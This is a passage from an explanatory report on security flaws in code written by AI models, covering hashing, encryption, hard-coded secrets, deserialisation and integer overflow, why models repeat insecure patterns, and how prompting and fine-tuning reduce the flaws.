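stored = hashlib.pbkdf2_hmac("sha256", password.encode(), salt, 600_000)
```

With 600,000 rounds, the same search takes at least two days. The salt, a random value that the program stores beside the hash, forces the attacker to repeat the search for every user and makes tables of precalculated hashes useless. Blain and Noiseux used such a table in *Broken by Default* (2026) to recover a six-letter password from its SHA-256 hash in 0.01 milliseconds.

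Whether a hash function is unsafe depends on what it is used for. MD5 is unsafe for digital signatures because attackers can make two files with the same hash, but it is fine for finding duplicate photos. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examined code from real ChatGPT conversations between April 2023 and May 2024. Of 264 conversations with hash functions, 54 had code that broke at least one security rule, mostly by using MD5 or SHA-1. The rules look for patterns in the code, not the purpose of the hash, so some of these uses may have been harmless.

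The same applies to random numbers (CWE-330). Python's `random` module is fine for a dice game but unsafe for a password-reset code, because somebody who sees enough of its output can predict what comes next. Calling `secrets.token_urlsafe()` instead fixes this. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues checked what the random numbers were for, they found only two cases in 2,810 Python snippets and 15 in 150 Java snippets. Fu and colleagues, who relied on scanners, found predictable random values more often than any other weakness.

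### Encryption

This line of Java looks safe:

```java
Cipher cipher = Cipher.getInstance("AES");
```

AES is a strong encryption algorithm, but Java's standard library normally runs it in ECB mode unless the programmer chooses another. ECB encrypts identical blocks of data identically, so someone without the key can still see where the data repeats. A better choice is `"AES/GCM/NoPadding"`, which also detects tampering. GCM needs a new nonce, or "number used once", for every message. Reusing a nonce with the same key lets an attacker forge messages and learn something about their contents.

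Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, asked three models for 240 encryption programs in Rust, of which only 56 compiled. CodeQL reported two flaws in those, both false alarms, while the team's own analyser found flaws, including reused nonces, in 57%. The analyser also looks for code that crashes when encryption fails, so some of its findings may be minor. Many of the programs may be near copies, because the team generated ten for each combination of model, algorithm and prompt at a setting that minimises random variation.

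*From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes* (Lu, Spero and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 12 kinds of Java security task, each worded three ways, with no mention of security in the requests. GPT-5.5, with its reasoning mode off, misused a security function in 36.6% of its valid programs, and Llama 3.3 did so in 58.5%. The tasks come from a study by Mousavi and colleagues, who found misuse in about 70% of ChatGPT's programs.

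The results varied greatly by task. No mistakes were detected in either model's code for digital signatures or public-key encryption, but every valid Llama program for encryption with one shared key had a flaw. GPT-5.5 still had trouble turning passwords into encryption keys, storing keys and setting up secure connections. Lu and colleagues suggest that the difficult tasks involve several security decisions that the request leaves open, such as where the password comes from and how many rounds of hashing to use.

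The test may have contributed to some of the mistakes by requiring a complete program with a `main` function "to test". A program that tests itself has no user to ask for a password, so a model could reasonably put a sample password in the code, which would count as misuse. This doesn't justify a constant salt or a low number of rounds, because a test program can easily use a random salt and enough rounds.

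The same research group published ten pairs of secure and insecure choices in October:

| Choice | Insecure | Secure |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | Fixed in the code | Random |
| Encryption mode | ECB | CBC |
| Starting value for CBC | Constant | Random |
| RSA key length | 1,024 bits | 2,048 bits |
| Random number generator | General-purpose | Cryptographic |
| Salt | Constant | Random |
| Rounds of password hashing | 100 | 100,000 |
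| Password | Fixed in the code | Read from the environment |
| Hash function | SHA-1 | SHA-256 |
| Message authentication | HMAC-MD5 | HMAC-SHA-256 |

Most of the repairs change only a name or a number. The table comes from *Many Repairs, One Direction* (Lu, Jayasundara and colleagues, 2026), which tested five small models on tasks involving these choices. The models made the secure choice in 46% to 64% of their programs. Larger models might do much better.

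A different standard would give different rates. CBC is safer than ECB but doesn't detect tampering by itself, and one rule in the ChatGPT study flags encryption modes for that reason. OWASP now recommends 600,000 rounds of the password hashing shown above, so a program that uses 100,000 would pass this test but not meet OWASP's recommendation.

### Placeholder secrets

Example code also often contains fixed passwords and keys (CWE-798). Many web applications use a secret key to sign the token that a visitor receives at login, which records who they are and what they may do. These lines load the key:

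```python
SECRET = os.environ.get("JWT_SECRET", "supersecretkey")   # unsafe
SECRET = os.environ["JWT_SECRET"]                         # safe
```

Both lines read the key from the environment, a set of values kept outside the code. If no key is set there, the unsafe line uses `supersecretkey` without warning, and logins still work. The safe line stops the program with an error. Example code may avoid the safe line because that error annoys people trying out the application.

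For Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), a researcher had models write 20,656 "production-ready" web applications. The string `supersecretkey` appeared in 1,182 of them, or 5.7%. Each model tended to reuse particular secrets, and GPT-5 used `supersecretjwt` most often. On a restaurant ordering site written by GPT-5, the researcher logged in as a customer, changed the token's role from "customer" to "admin", signed it with that secret and gained access to the admin dashboard.

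Many applications also came with a default account, such as `user@example.com` with the password `password123`. An attacker can try these credentials without forging a token.

Invicti concludes that secrets like these are now the most frequent security flaws in such applications, while SQL injection and cross-site scripting were rarer than its researcher expected. The ranking is uncertain because most of the serious scanner findings he checked were false alarms, and he fully reviewed only a few dozen applications. Some of the secrets were in configuration files, where a careful user would replace them before putting the site online. Invicti also sells a scanner that now checks for these secrets. SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws* independently lists exposed secrets among the most common of 434 flaws in AI-generated applications.

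### Real secrets in AI-assisted commits

Placeholder secrets are dangerous because people can guess them, and so are real keys that somebody publishes by accident. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) covers accidental leaks in public commits, the saved changes to projects on GitHub. GitGuardian sells software that finds leaked secrets, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

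The company scanned 1.94 billion commits from 2025 and found 28.65 million new secrets, or about 15 per 1,000 commits. It identified AI-assisted commits by their recorded author or co-author. It reports a rate of 3.2%, or 32 per 1,000, for commits that named Claude Code as co-author, roughly double the overall rate.

The yearly average doesn't fit the monthly figures. Claude Code's monthly rate peaked at 31 per 1,000 in August and had fallen to 13 by December, about the same as for human commits. A yearly average can't be higher than the highest month, and GitGuardian doesn't explain the discrepancy.

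Claude Code's commits also had about twice as many lines as human commits on average from April onwards. At the August peak, its rate per commit was about 2.4 times the human rate, so its rate per line may have been only about 1.2 times as high. GitGuardian links the later fall to better models or better working practices, and notes that it coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Smaller commits could also be part of the reason, but the report is inconsistent about whether they had shrunk to the size of human commits by the end of the year.

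These leaks are also poor evidence of what models write on their own. A model can invent a secret such as `supersecretkey`, but not a working key for somebody's payment account. Usually a person supplied the key, and then that person or the model put it in a file that later became public. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found real keys in 111 ChatGPT conversations, and users had supplied them in 84. GitGuardian itself warns against treating the higher rate as simply a failure of the tool, because developers control what they commit. In pull requests, Kraishan found fixed passwords and keys less often in agents' code than in human code.

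### Dangerous functions and unsafe deserialisation

Unlike `gets`, which is never safe, some functions are dangerous only in some uses. MITRE lists these under CWE-676, and the C function `scanf` is an example:

```c
char name[50];
scanf("%s", name);     // unsafe
scanf("%49s", name);   // safe
```

The unsafe call writes past the end of the buffer if the name has 50 or more letters. Limiting the name to 49 letters leaves one byte to mark the end of the text.

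Khanmohammadi and colleagues found risky C functions in 581 snippets, of which 378 used `scanf` and only 11 used `gets`. The rules forbid these functions altogether, so they would presumably flag even `scanf("%d", &age)`, which reads a number and can't overflow a text buffer. The count is therefore a better guide to how often ChatGPT used these functions than to how often it used them dangerously. In Schreiber and Tippe's study, CWE-676 made up 35% of the findings in Copilot's JavaScript, but that was only 14 findings.

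Deserialisation means turning stored data back into objects that a program can use. Python's `pickle` can do this for almost any object, but the data can also include instructions to run a function. Suppose a shop keeps each customer's basket in a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and sends back:

```python
data = base64.b64decode(request.cookies["basket"])
basket = pickle.loads(data)   # unsafe
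basket = json.loads(data)     # safe, if the shop also saves baskets as JSON
```

A customer can edit the cookie. If the shop loads it with `pickle`, the edited cookie can run commands on the shop's server (CWE-502). A JSON cookie can only contain data, but the shop still has to check that the customer hasn't lowered the prices.

In Khanmohammadi and colleagues' tables, 30 of the 273 Java snippets in the deserialisation category broke a rule. They report that all 30 cases of deserialisation in ChatGPT's Java lacked security checks and that ChatGPT never mentioned the danger, but this count leaves out the snippets that broke no rule. Some of the 30 involve XML files, not Java objects. The danger also depends on the source of the data, since a program that loads only files it saved itself is much safer.

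### When a number is too large

Memory mistakes can also come from simple multiplication. Suppose a C program has to store *n* temperature readings, each of which takes four bytes:

```c
int *readings = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

The function `malloc` reserves memory, and `sizeof(int)` is usually 4. If *n* is 100, the program reserves 400 bytes. On a 32-bit computer, the largest size it can represent is 4,294,967,295, after which the count starts again from zero. If *n* is 1,073,741,825, the calculation goes like this:

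1,073,741,825 × 4 = 4,294,967,300

4,294,967,300 − 4,294,967,296 = 4

The program reserves four bytes, enough for one reading, and then tries to store more than a billion. The second reading overwrites memory beyond those four bytes. This is an integer overflow (CWE-190) that leads to a buffer overflow.

Blain and Noiseux tested seven models for such mistakes with 500 prompts, 100 in each of five categories. One prompt asks for a C function that reads *n* integers from a file and returns them as an array. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout. Of the 3,500 programs the models wrote, 55.8% had at least one detected flaw. GPT-4o had the highest rate, 62.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the lowest, 48.4%.

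| Category | Programs with a flaw | Approximate number out of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Integer arithmetic | 87% | 609 |
| Memory allocation | 67% | 469 |
| Input handling | 56% | 392 |
| Password hashing and login | 44% | 308 |
| Cryptography | 25% | 175 |

Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, the company that makes the COBALT detector. They argue that only formal verification can establish whether flaws like these are exploitable, a conclusion that favours their product.

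### What the proofs establish

COBALT first searches for suspicious patterns, such as a multiplication inside `malloc` with no check before it. It then turns the possible flaw into a formula and passes it to Z3, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. For the line above, the formula is:

*n* × 4 < *n*

This can happen in 32-bit arithmetic, though not with ordinary positive numbers. Z3 can return *n* = 1,073,741,825, for which the left side is 4. Blain and Noiseux call such a result a formal proof that the flaw is exploitable.

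The proof is correct but covers less than that description suggests, because Z3 can assign *n* any 32-bit value, even one an attacker could not supply. If other code limits *n* to 1,000, the line is harmless, but the formula still has the same solution. This formula has a solution for any common data type larger than one byte, so the pattern search mostly determines which lines are flagged.

The formula also assumes 32-bit sizes, while most laptops and servers now use 64-bit ones. On those machines, the program would try to allocate about 4.3 gigabytes, and the allocation would either succeed or fail without the size wrapping round to four bytes. The flaw is still dangerous on small 32-bit devices, which often run C.

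Only 1,055 of the roughly 1,950 flawed programs come with a proof, and the other findings are based on pattern matching. Blain and Noiseux also tried to exploit seven selected findings, and six attempts worked. Four caused memory errors, one cracked a password hash and one injected SQL.

Other tools rarely report these overflows. In an earlier version of the test, with 50 prompts, COBALT had proofs for 90 of the 250 programs. CodeQL flagged none of those 90, and Semgrep flagged two, but for a different risky function in the same code. CodeQL usually looks for a path from untrusted data to the calculation, which a single function may not contain. This avoids many false alarms, but it also means that a ranking based on CodeQL or Semgrep could place integer overflow near the bottom even if it were very common.

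Of the 90 programs in the earlier set, 22 were in Python, where whole numbers can grow as large as memory allows. The Z3 proofs for those 22 may concern some other flaw, but Blain and Noiseux don't explain what Z3 proved.

### Asking the models to review their code

Blain and Noiseux gave 89 of the 90 programs back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models recognised 70 (79%) as vulnerable. Mistral Large caught all 17 of its own, and GPT-4o caught 12 of its 18.

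Blain and Noiseux conclude that the models contain knowledge of these flaws but don't apply it when generating code. This is plausible, but the experiment included no safe programs for comparison, so a model that called every program vulnerable would have scored 100%. A fairer test would mix in corrected versions and require the model to identify the line with the overflow.

### Validation or a risky function

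There are two good ways to repair the temperature program:

```c
if (n < 1 || n > 10000) return NULL;        // check the number
int *readings = malloc(n * sizeof(int));

int *readings = calloc(n, sizeof(int));     // or use another function
```

The first repair is input validation. The second replaces the risky call with `calloc`, which does the multiplication itself and, in modern libraries, returns an error if the result is too large. The program must still check for that error. MITRE's main hierarchy uses neither label and puts integer overflow under incorrect calculation. MITRE's version of the Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, however, puts it under input validation.

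In *Broken by Default*, the share of flawed programs classed as validation and encoding failures depends on which categories are included. Counting only the input-handling category gives about 392 of the 1,953 flawed programs, or 20%. Adding integer arithmetic and memory allocation raises the count to 1,470, or 75%. Both percentages also depend on the test having the same number of prompts in each category.

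Validation is the better label when *n* comes from outside the program, such as from the header of an uploaded file. If the program counts the readings itself, there is no input to validate, and the fault lies in the calculation. Since a short generated function often doesn't show where *n* comes from, it is most useful to report integer overflow separately. Readers can then add it to whichever group they are comparing.

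## How learning from existing code leads models to repeat insecure patterns

Researchers often attribute insecure generated code to the code that models learn from. Public projects contain many database queries built by joining strings, hardcoded passwords and unchecked multiplications, and a model trained on those projects writes more of them. In this process, called pattern recall, a model writes the form of code most familiar from training without checking whether it is safe in context. Pattern recall doesn't require word-for-word copying, which is rare according to earlier research cited in *Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025).

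Many papers treat it as settled that models learn insecure patterns from existing code, but an insecure function doesn't show where its flaw came from, and other explanations predict many of the same flaws. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025), for example, shows an AI-written encryption function that uses ECB mode and a fixed key, and attributes both flaws to training data. Wang and colleagues inferred pattern recall from the types of vulnerability they found.

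### From training examples to generated code

In pre-training, a model learns from an enormous amount of public text and code to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. This training doesn't reward the model for preferring secure code. Veracode thinks the code examples are unlikely to be labeled as secure or insecure, and notes that some come from projects like WebGoat, which contains deliberate security flaws.

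When the model writes code, it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software running it picks one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly that choice favours the likeliest tokens. If the model gives the insecure form of a line probability *p* and the secure form 1 − *p*, then at temperature *T*:

chance of the insecure form = *p*^(1/*T*) / (*p*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*))

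Suppose 70% of the relevant examples in a training set paste a name into an SQL query, 30% use a parameterized query, and the model has learned these proportions exactly.

| Temperature | Calculation | Insecure queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3) | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) | 84% |
| 0 (always the likeliest form) | None needed | 100% |

A model can therefore write insecure queries more often than the people it learned from. But if 70% of the examples were secure, a model that always chose the most likely form would never write the insecure one.

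A real model chooses between two forms over several tokens, and the probabilities depend on all the preceding text, including the library, the variable names and the rest of the file. The 70% is therefore a share of examples in similar situations, not of all code.

### What later training changes

Developers then train the model further so that it follows instructions and writes code that works. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a simple score for code:

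reward = tests passed / total tests

Suppose the query task has ten tests, all with names like Smith. A query with the name pasted into the SQL string and a parameterized query both pass all ten, so both get a reward of 1 and training favours neither. If the parameterized query were slightly harder to get right, training would push the model towards the insecure pasted one.

A single test with the name O'Reilly would fail if the code pasted the name directly into an SQL query, because the apostrophe would break the query. Tests of ordinary behaviour can therefore catch insecure SQL by accident, but they seldom catch missing encoding in a log or web page.

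Code with real vulnerabilities can also pass careful tests. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses 145 tasks built from known vulnerabilities in 51 projects. Experts wrote tests for each task, covering typical and boundary inputs, and the vulnerable code passed every test. The researchers required this by design, so it doesn't show how often a project's own tests miss a vulnerability.

Developers can reward security as well. *SecureCodeRL* uses this formula:

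reward = 0.6 × function score + 0.4 × security score

A static analysis tool lowers the security score when it finds a problem. If it gave the pasted query a security score of 0, that query would earn 0.6 and the parameterized query would earn 1. But in the paper's pilot evaluation, the tool found no problems in any program, so every program got the full security score and the extra term made no difference.

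Later training probably explains some of the differences between current models. In Veracode's October 2025 results, GPT-5 Mini passed 72% of the tasks and GPT-5-chat only 52%. Veracode believes that most models learn from essentially the same public code. If so, the gap must come mainly from something else. The company suggests that OpenAI may have trained its reasoning models on security tasks or on examples of careful reasoning about security.

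### How much insecure code the training data contains

Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, looked for known vulnerabilities in The Stack v2, a public collection of code for training models. They matched its files to the histories of almost all public projects to find files that had later been repaired. In the cleaned version of the collection, 19,944 files had a newer version that fixed a known vulnerability, and the fixes mentioned 6,947 different CVE numbers.

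That is only about one in 4,400 of the 87 million files in the cleaned version. But the method finds a vulnerability only if the description of the fix includes its CVE number, and most insecure code never gets one. Jahanshahi and Mockus also acknowledge that they assume, without testing it, a link between flaws in the training data and flaws in the output.

Improta and colleagues ran the Semgrep scanner on 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack. It flagged 4.98% of them, but only a fifth of those, or about 1% of all the functions, had security problems. Unsafe deserialisation was the most common security problem, and the top five also included SQL injection, command injection and weak cryptography.

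Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, ran a different scanner, Bandit, on 113,811 Python functions from another collection, and it flagged 6% of them. The results differ partly because Bandit treats a web request without a time limit as a security problem, while Improta and colleagues count it as a lapse in good practice.

None of these figures corresponds to the 70% in the SQL example. Most functions never query a database, so insecure SQL could be rare among all functions and still be the usual way to write a query. A proper test of pattern recall would count the secure and insecure forms in similar situations and compare those counts with what a model writes. Blain and Noiseux come close when they argue that C code on the internet "overwhelmingly lacks" overflow checks before `malloc`, but they offer this as a likely explanation for their results, without a count.

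### Experiments with cleaner training data

Improta and colleagues also changed the training data and measured the effect. They further trained one copy of DeepSeek-Coder, a small model with 1.3 billion parameters, on all 4.4 million functions, and another copy on the same set without the functions that Semgrep had flagged or couldn't parse. Each copy then wrote functions from the same 551,641 short descriptions.

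The last column is a calculation from the shares they report for each kind of problem.

| Model | Functions with a problem | All findings | Security findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 7.09% | 62,715 | About 5,100 |
| Trained on all functions | 5.85% | 73,251 | About 5,000 |
| Trained on cleaned functions | 2.16% | 22,466 | About 2,800 |

The copy of the model trained on the cleaned functions had 69% fewer findings overall and 45% fewer security findings than the copy trained on all the functions. The two copies were about equally good at writing working code, solving 51% and 50% of a standard set of problems.

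This is good evidence that the security of training code affects the security of generated code, at least for a small model. The size of the effect is less certain because the same scanner, Semgrep, selected the training examples and checked the results. The model may have learned to avoid what Semgrep flags, which is not always insecure. In one example, the model trained on all the functions hashed a vehicle's listing number with MD5, which might be harmless there, while the other model used SHA-256.

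The experiment also changed only the last stage of training. Both copies had already learned from 2 trillion tokens, mostly code, and many of the remaining flaws may have come from that data.

Models also make mistakes of their own. The model trained on all the functions often left out the parentheses in a method call or wrote an `if` statement that did the same thing in both cases, though neither mistake was common in the training data.

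Xia and Alalfi ran a similar experiment with five requests, but their models wrote mostly broken code. Only the request to look up a user in a database produced a usable comparison. The model trained on unfiltered code pasted the username into the query, while the model trained on filtered code used question marks as placeholders. Even these two answers needed corrections, and Xia and Alalfi call their evidence weak.

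### One mistake that spread for fifteen years

Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, traced one insecure piece of JavaScript from its early copies to the chatbots. The code is a small web server that sends visitors the files they ask for, and the mistake is in this line:

```javascript
const filename = path.join(process.cwd(), uri);
```

The line joins the server's folder to the path that a visitor requests, which allows path traversal with `../`.

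The oldest copy the team found dates from 2010, on GitHub's site for sharing short pieces of code. Commenters warned about the flaw in 2012, 2014 and 2018, but others insisted the code was safe. The code spread to a Stack Overflow page with over 758,000 views, a document by Mozilla's developer community and several programming courses. The researchers found 1,756 GitHub projects that they could attack this way.

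They think the code seemed safe because of how people tested it. Web browsers and `curl`, a common tool for sending web requests, normally remove `../` from an address before sending it. Somebody who tried the attack in a browser would therefore see it fail and could conclude that the code was safe, but an attacker can use a program that sends the address unchanged.

The team then asked popular chatbots, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Microsoft's Copilot, to write such a server without outside libraries. Of the 80 programs, 76 were vulnerable.

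Akhoundali and colleagues conclude that the chatbots learned the insecure pattern, which is likely given how widely it had spread. But joining the two paths is also the obvious way to write the program, and the request ruled out libraries that check paths automatically. A programmer or model that had never seen the pattern could easily make the same mistake.

### Copying from the same project

Models can also pick up insecure patterns from the project they are working on. In an early test of GitHub Copilot, Pearce and colleagues found that adding a secure or vulnerable function to the prompt changed the security of the code Copilot wrote next. At that time, Copilot mostly completed the code around the cursor. Current agents open a project's files themselves, so they read far more code that they might imitate.

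Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, asked recent agents, including ones using Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to add a new web application to a project that already contained unrelated applications. The researchers prepared secure and insecure versions of the existing applications. The insecure versions reduced the share of new applications that both worked and were secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, compared with a project containing no other applications.

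The effect was much larger in real C and C++ projects. The agents filled in missing code where a memory error had once occurred, while similar code elsewhere in the project either had or lacked the necessary check. On average, the share of secure answers was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. This part of the study had only 20 pairs of tasks. It also had no version without similar code, so it can't separate the harm done by bad examples from the benefit of good ones.

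Insecure neighbouring code made little difference when its flaws couldn't occur in the new application. This suggests that the agents were copying particular patterns, not just matching a generally careless style. When asked to explain their insecure choices, the agents mentioned following other code in 76.5% of cases. A model's explanation of its own choices may be wrong, so the controlled comparison is better evidence.

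Yu and colleagues found similar effects when they changed one piece of context at a time. Adding a single insecure example raised the share of code that worked but was exploitable by 6.3 percentage points, even when the model could also see the right check. Hiding the check lowered the share of secure code by up to 8.1 points.

In one test, the task is to read the dimensions of a GIF image. The request doesn't mention that the width could be zero, and a zero width makes the program divide by zero. In four versions of the test, GPT-5.4 was given other code from the project that had no check for this, and its program failed the attack every time. When it was given the code for another image format, which rejects a width of zero, it wrote the same check and passed every time.

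*SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, found that models shown a vulnerable function didn't reproduce its flaw more often than models shown the repaired version. The test used short, single functions, which models may be less likely to imitate than similar code in the project they are extending.

A model can copy a pattern from a project's existing code or recall one from training. Copying from the project can be sensible, since programmers usually want new code to match the old, but both can lead the model to repeat a pattern without checking whether it is safe.

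### Whether models can tell the difference

When asked to review their own vulnerable code, Sun and colleagues' agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. They could often distinguish secure code from insecure code, so they were not limited to following whatever was common.

Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, looked for the distinction inside six small models. They showed each model pairs of programs that differed only in security, along with an answer choosing one of the pair, and recorded the numbers that the model computed in its middle layers. The average difference between secure and insecure choices gives a direction in those numbers:

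security direction = average for secure choices − average for insecure choices

They then compared this direction with the model's internal numbers for individual tokens. In a password function that used MD5, the numbers for some tokens pointed strongly the opposite way. The numbers also formed separate clusters for different flaws, such as missing input validation and memory errors.

When the researchers added the security direction to Llama 3.1's internal activations while it was writing a database program, the model used a parameterized query. When they subtracted the direction, the model pasted the text directly into the query. The direction therefore affects what the model writes.

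Wendlinger and colleagues say that models are often "aware" of flaws as they write them. A more cautious reading is that the models contain information about security that doesn't always determine which code they write. This fits pattern recall, in which a model can reproduce a common form even though it could classify that form as unsafe. It also fits training that rewards only working code. The models they studied had at most 16 billion parameters, so larger ones might behave differently.

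Models that reason before answering can also repeat insecure patterns. *SecReason* (2026) found that 13.2% to 35.6% of their working programs failed security tests, depending on the model, and that the insecure code usually appeared early in the reasoning.

### Rival explanations

Three other explanations compete with pattern recall, although more than one could be true.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
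|---|---|
| Pattern recall | Security depends on the code a model learned from, so it varies between languages and changes with the training data. |
| Failure to trace data | Models do badly when safety depends on where a value came from, even if they can see all the relevant code. |
| No statement of what is trusted | Models do badly on the same tasks but improve when the code or the request says which values are unsafe. |
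| Training for function alone | Models leave out protections that ordinary tests don't check, and get better at writing working code without getting better at security. |

Veracode's results offer a way to compare these predictions, because its tasks cover four languages and four types of weakness.

### Why Java does worse

In Veracode's Spring 2026 results, models passed 62% of the Python tasks, 58% of the C# tasks and 57% of the JavaScript tasks, but only 29% of the Java tasks.

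Models did badly in Java even on the easier types, SQL injection and cryptography. They passed 29% of the Java tasks overall, and each of the four types had five tasks. Even if they had failed every task on cross-site scripting and log injection, they would have passed only 58% of the SQL injection and cryptography tasks, compared with an average of 84% for those two types across all languages.

Veracode says Java scores low because people have long used it for web servers and wrote much of the public code before safer methods became common. Python is older than Java, so age alone can't fully explain the score, and Veracode's explanation depends on Java having more old server code. If it does, we would expect models that repeat patterns from existing code to score low on Java. Difficulty tracing data wouldn't explain the result, because a parameterized query is safe wherever the data comes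 from.

Cotroneo and colleagues' results fit this explanation less well. Semgrep flagged a smaller share of their human-written Java functions than of their Python ones, although Java should have had more insecure examples for models to learn from. The comparison isn't decisive, because Semgrep has different rules for each language and these are shares of all functions. Java's libraries could also contribute to Veracode's Java results, since some of their shortest calls are unsafe, such as the one that encrypts in ECB mode by default. Or Veracode's Java tasks may be harder.

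Veracode has also described the trend in Java inconsistently. In October 2025 it wrote that newer models were getting noticeably better at writing secure Java and suggested that AI companies were training them for business languages. By spring it called the rate of secure Java code stubbornly low. If Java scores do rise while public code stays much the same, later training is the more likely reason.

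### Why SQL injection is less common than expected

Veracode argues that a model "learns from frequency, not correctness" and that its training data will have contained far more SQL queries built by concatenating strings than parameterized ones. If both claims were true, models should usually write insecure queries, but they passed 82% of Veracode's SQL tasks.

Frequency could still explain this if parameterized queries are more common than Veracode thinks. In the temperature example, a model at temperature 0.5 would write secure queries 82% of the time if 68% of the relevant training examples were secure. Veracode provides no count of secure examples.

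The number of code examples may also matter less than what people write about them. Security guides and code reviews repeatedly warn against building queries by pasting in user input, and models learn from those warnings too. Veracode gives these warnings as a reason models can recognise the pattern.

Training that rewards only working code could also explain the SQL results, because a query with user input pasted into it can fail when the input contains an apostrophe. Cryptography is a better test of that explanation. A program usually works as well with a weak algorithm as with a strong one, so models trained only to produce working code should do poorly on cryptography tasks, but they passed 86% of them.

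*Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) suggests that models write relatively safe encryption code because public projects often follow standard secure practices for encryption, and that safety training may also help. Models would then be repeating common patterns here too, as they do when they produce insecure code. This may apply more to the choice of algorithm than to keys and passwords, where example code often contains placeholders.

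### What log injection can and can't show

Models passed only 13% of the log injection tasks. Veracode attributes this to the difficulty of tracing data, but the other explanations would also account for a low score, because most logging code doesn't encode its values and ordinary tests don't detect the omission.

Veracode found that when models did clean a value, it was often because the variable had a common name such as `username`, which many training examples clean. This suggests that the models were recalling patterns, because a model that traced data would respond to where the value came from, whatever its name.

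Yu and colleagues' work further supports the idea that models aren't told what is trusted. In 99 of their 145 tasks, a programmer could work out the security requirement only by reading other code in the project. Coding agents can look for that code, but they saw the relevant check in only 27% to 36% of their attempts.

A small change to Veracode's test could help separate the explanations. Some log injection tasks could read the value directly from a web request, in the same function and under a neutral name like `value`. Others could add a comment saying the value is untrusted. If models still left the value unencoded in both cases, neither the difficulty of tracing data nor a missing statement of trust could be the main reason. If the comment made a large difference, the low scores would reflect the missing information more than habits learned from old code.

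## What reminders, reasoning, self-review and retraining change

Experiments with reminders and training can help test explanations for why models write insecure code. If a short reminder removes a weakness, the model could already write the secure code but didn't. If the weakness remains, the model may not have learned the fix, may lack information about the application, or may be unable to trace where a value came from. These experiments aren't conclusive, because a reminder can also fail if its wording is vague, or appear to fail if the scanner flags safe code.

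### Three prompts and a retrained model

*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* compares four remedies across five models: GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. The researchers took ten partly written Python programs, mostly for the web, and translated them into JavaScript, Java and Go. Each program targets one weakness, such as SQL injection, path traversal or a hard-coded password.

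Each model first filled the gaps without help, ten times for each program in each language. CodeQL, manual checks and a script for Go found weaknesses in most of these 2,000 answers. Depending on the model, 40% to 59% of the Go answers and 83% to 90% of the JavaScript answers had weaknesses.

Improper input validation (CWE-20) was the most common weakness overall, making up 44% of findings in JavaScript and 43% in Java. Path traversal was the most common in Go, at 33%, and error messages that reveal internal details (CWE-209) were the most common in Python, at 22%. Hard-coded passwords were common in all four languages.

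The researchers then tried four remedies:

- **Insecure example:** The prompt includes an insecure answer and tells the model not to write code like it.
- **General rules:** The prompt lists security advice, such as validating all input and preventing cross-site scripting and insecure deserialisation.
- **Self-written prompt:** The model writes its own instructions for secure coding, which the researchers add to the task.
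- **Fine-tuning:** The model trains further on 54 secure examples per language. OpenAI didn't offer this for GPT-5.

They measured improvement by severity as well as by number. Each CWE type has a severity score out of 10, and the improvement is:

improvement = (total severity before − total severity after) / total severity before

Replacing one command injection (9.8) with one revealing error message (5.4) counts as a 45% improvement, although the program still has one weakness. The table averages results across models.

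| Remedy | Fall in severity | Fall in answers with a weakness | Programs with a new type of weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure example | 20% | 12% | 20% |
| General rules | 44% | 36% | 23% |
| Self-written prompt | 60% | 46% | 20% |
| Fine-tuning | 80% | 65% | 11% |

The self-written prompt is the best test of these for what causes the weaknesses. Nobody told the model what secure code looks like, so the improvement must come from knowledge it already had.

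The fine-tuning result is harder to interpret. The training examples were secure answers to the same ten programs, about five for each, so a model could do well by remembering them. The researchers also checked the examples with CodeQL, so the models may have learned to avoid what CodeQL flags. When the fine-tuned models were tested on three new programs with the same types of weakness, much of the benefit remained. GPT-4.1's improvement in Python was 83% on the new programs and 74% on the originals, while DeepSeek's in Java was 61% on the new programs and 79% on the originals. Three programs are too few to show how the models would do on other code. In an earlier study the paper cites, training on real vulnerability fixes improved security by only about 6% in C and 5% in C++.

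### What each remedy removed and added

The next table shows the reduction for each weakness type where the paper gives one. "Weak" means the paper reports a poor result on the program that targets the weakness but gives no percentage for that type.

| Weakness | Insecure example | General rules | Self-written prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (89) | 100%, except GPT-5 | 100%, except GPT-5 | 100% | 100% |
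| Unsafe deserialisation (502) | 8% for GPT-4.1 | 100%, except GPT-5 | 100% | 100% |
| Command injection (78) | Under 50% | Weak for Gemini | 100% for GPT-4.1, weak for o4-mini | 82% for Gemini, 89% for o4-mini |
| Path traversal (22) | Weak | Not given | Weak for GPT-4.1 | 87% for Gemini, 62% for GPT-4.1 |
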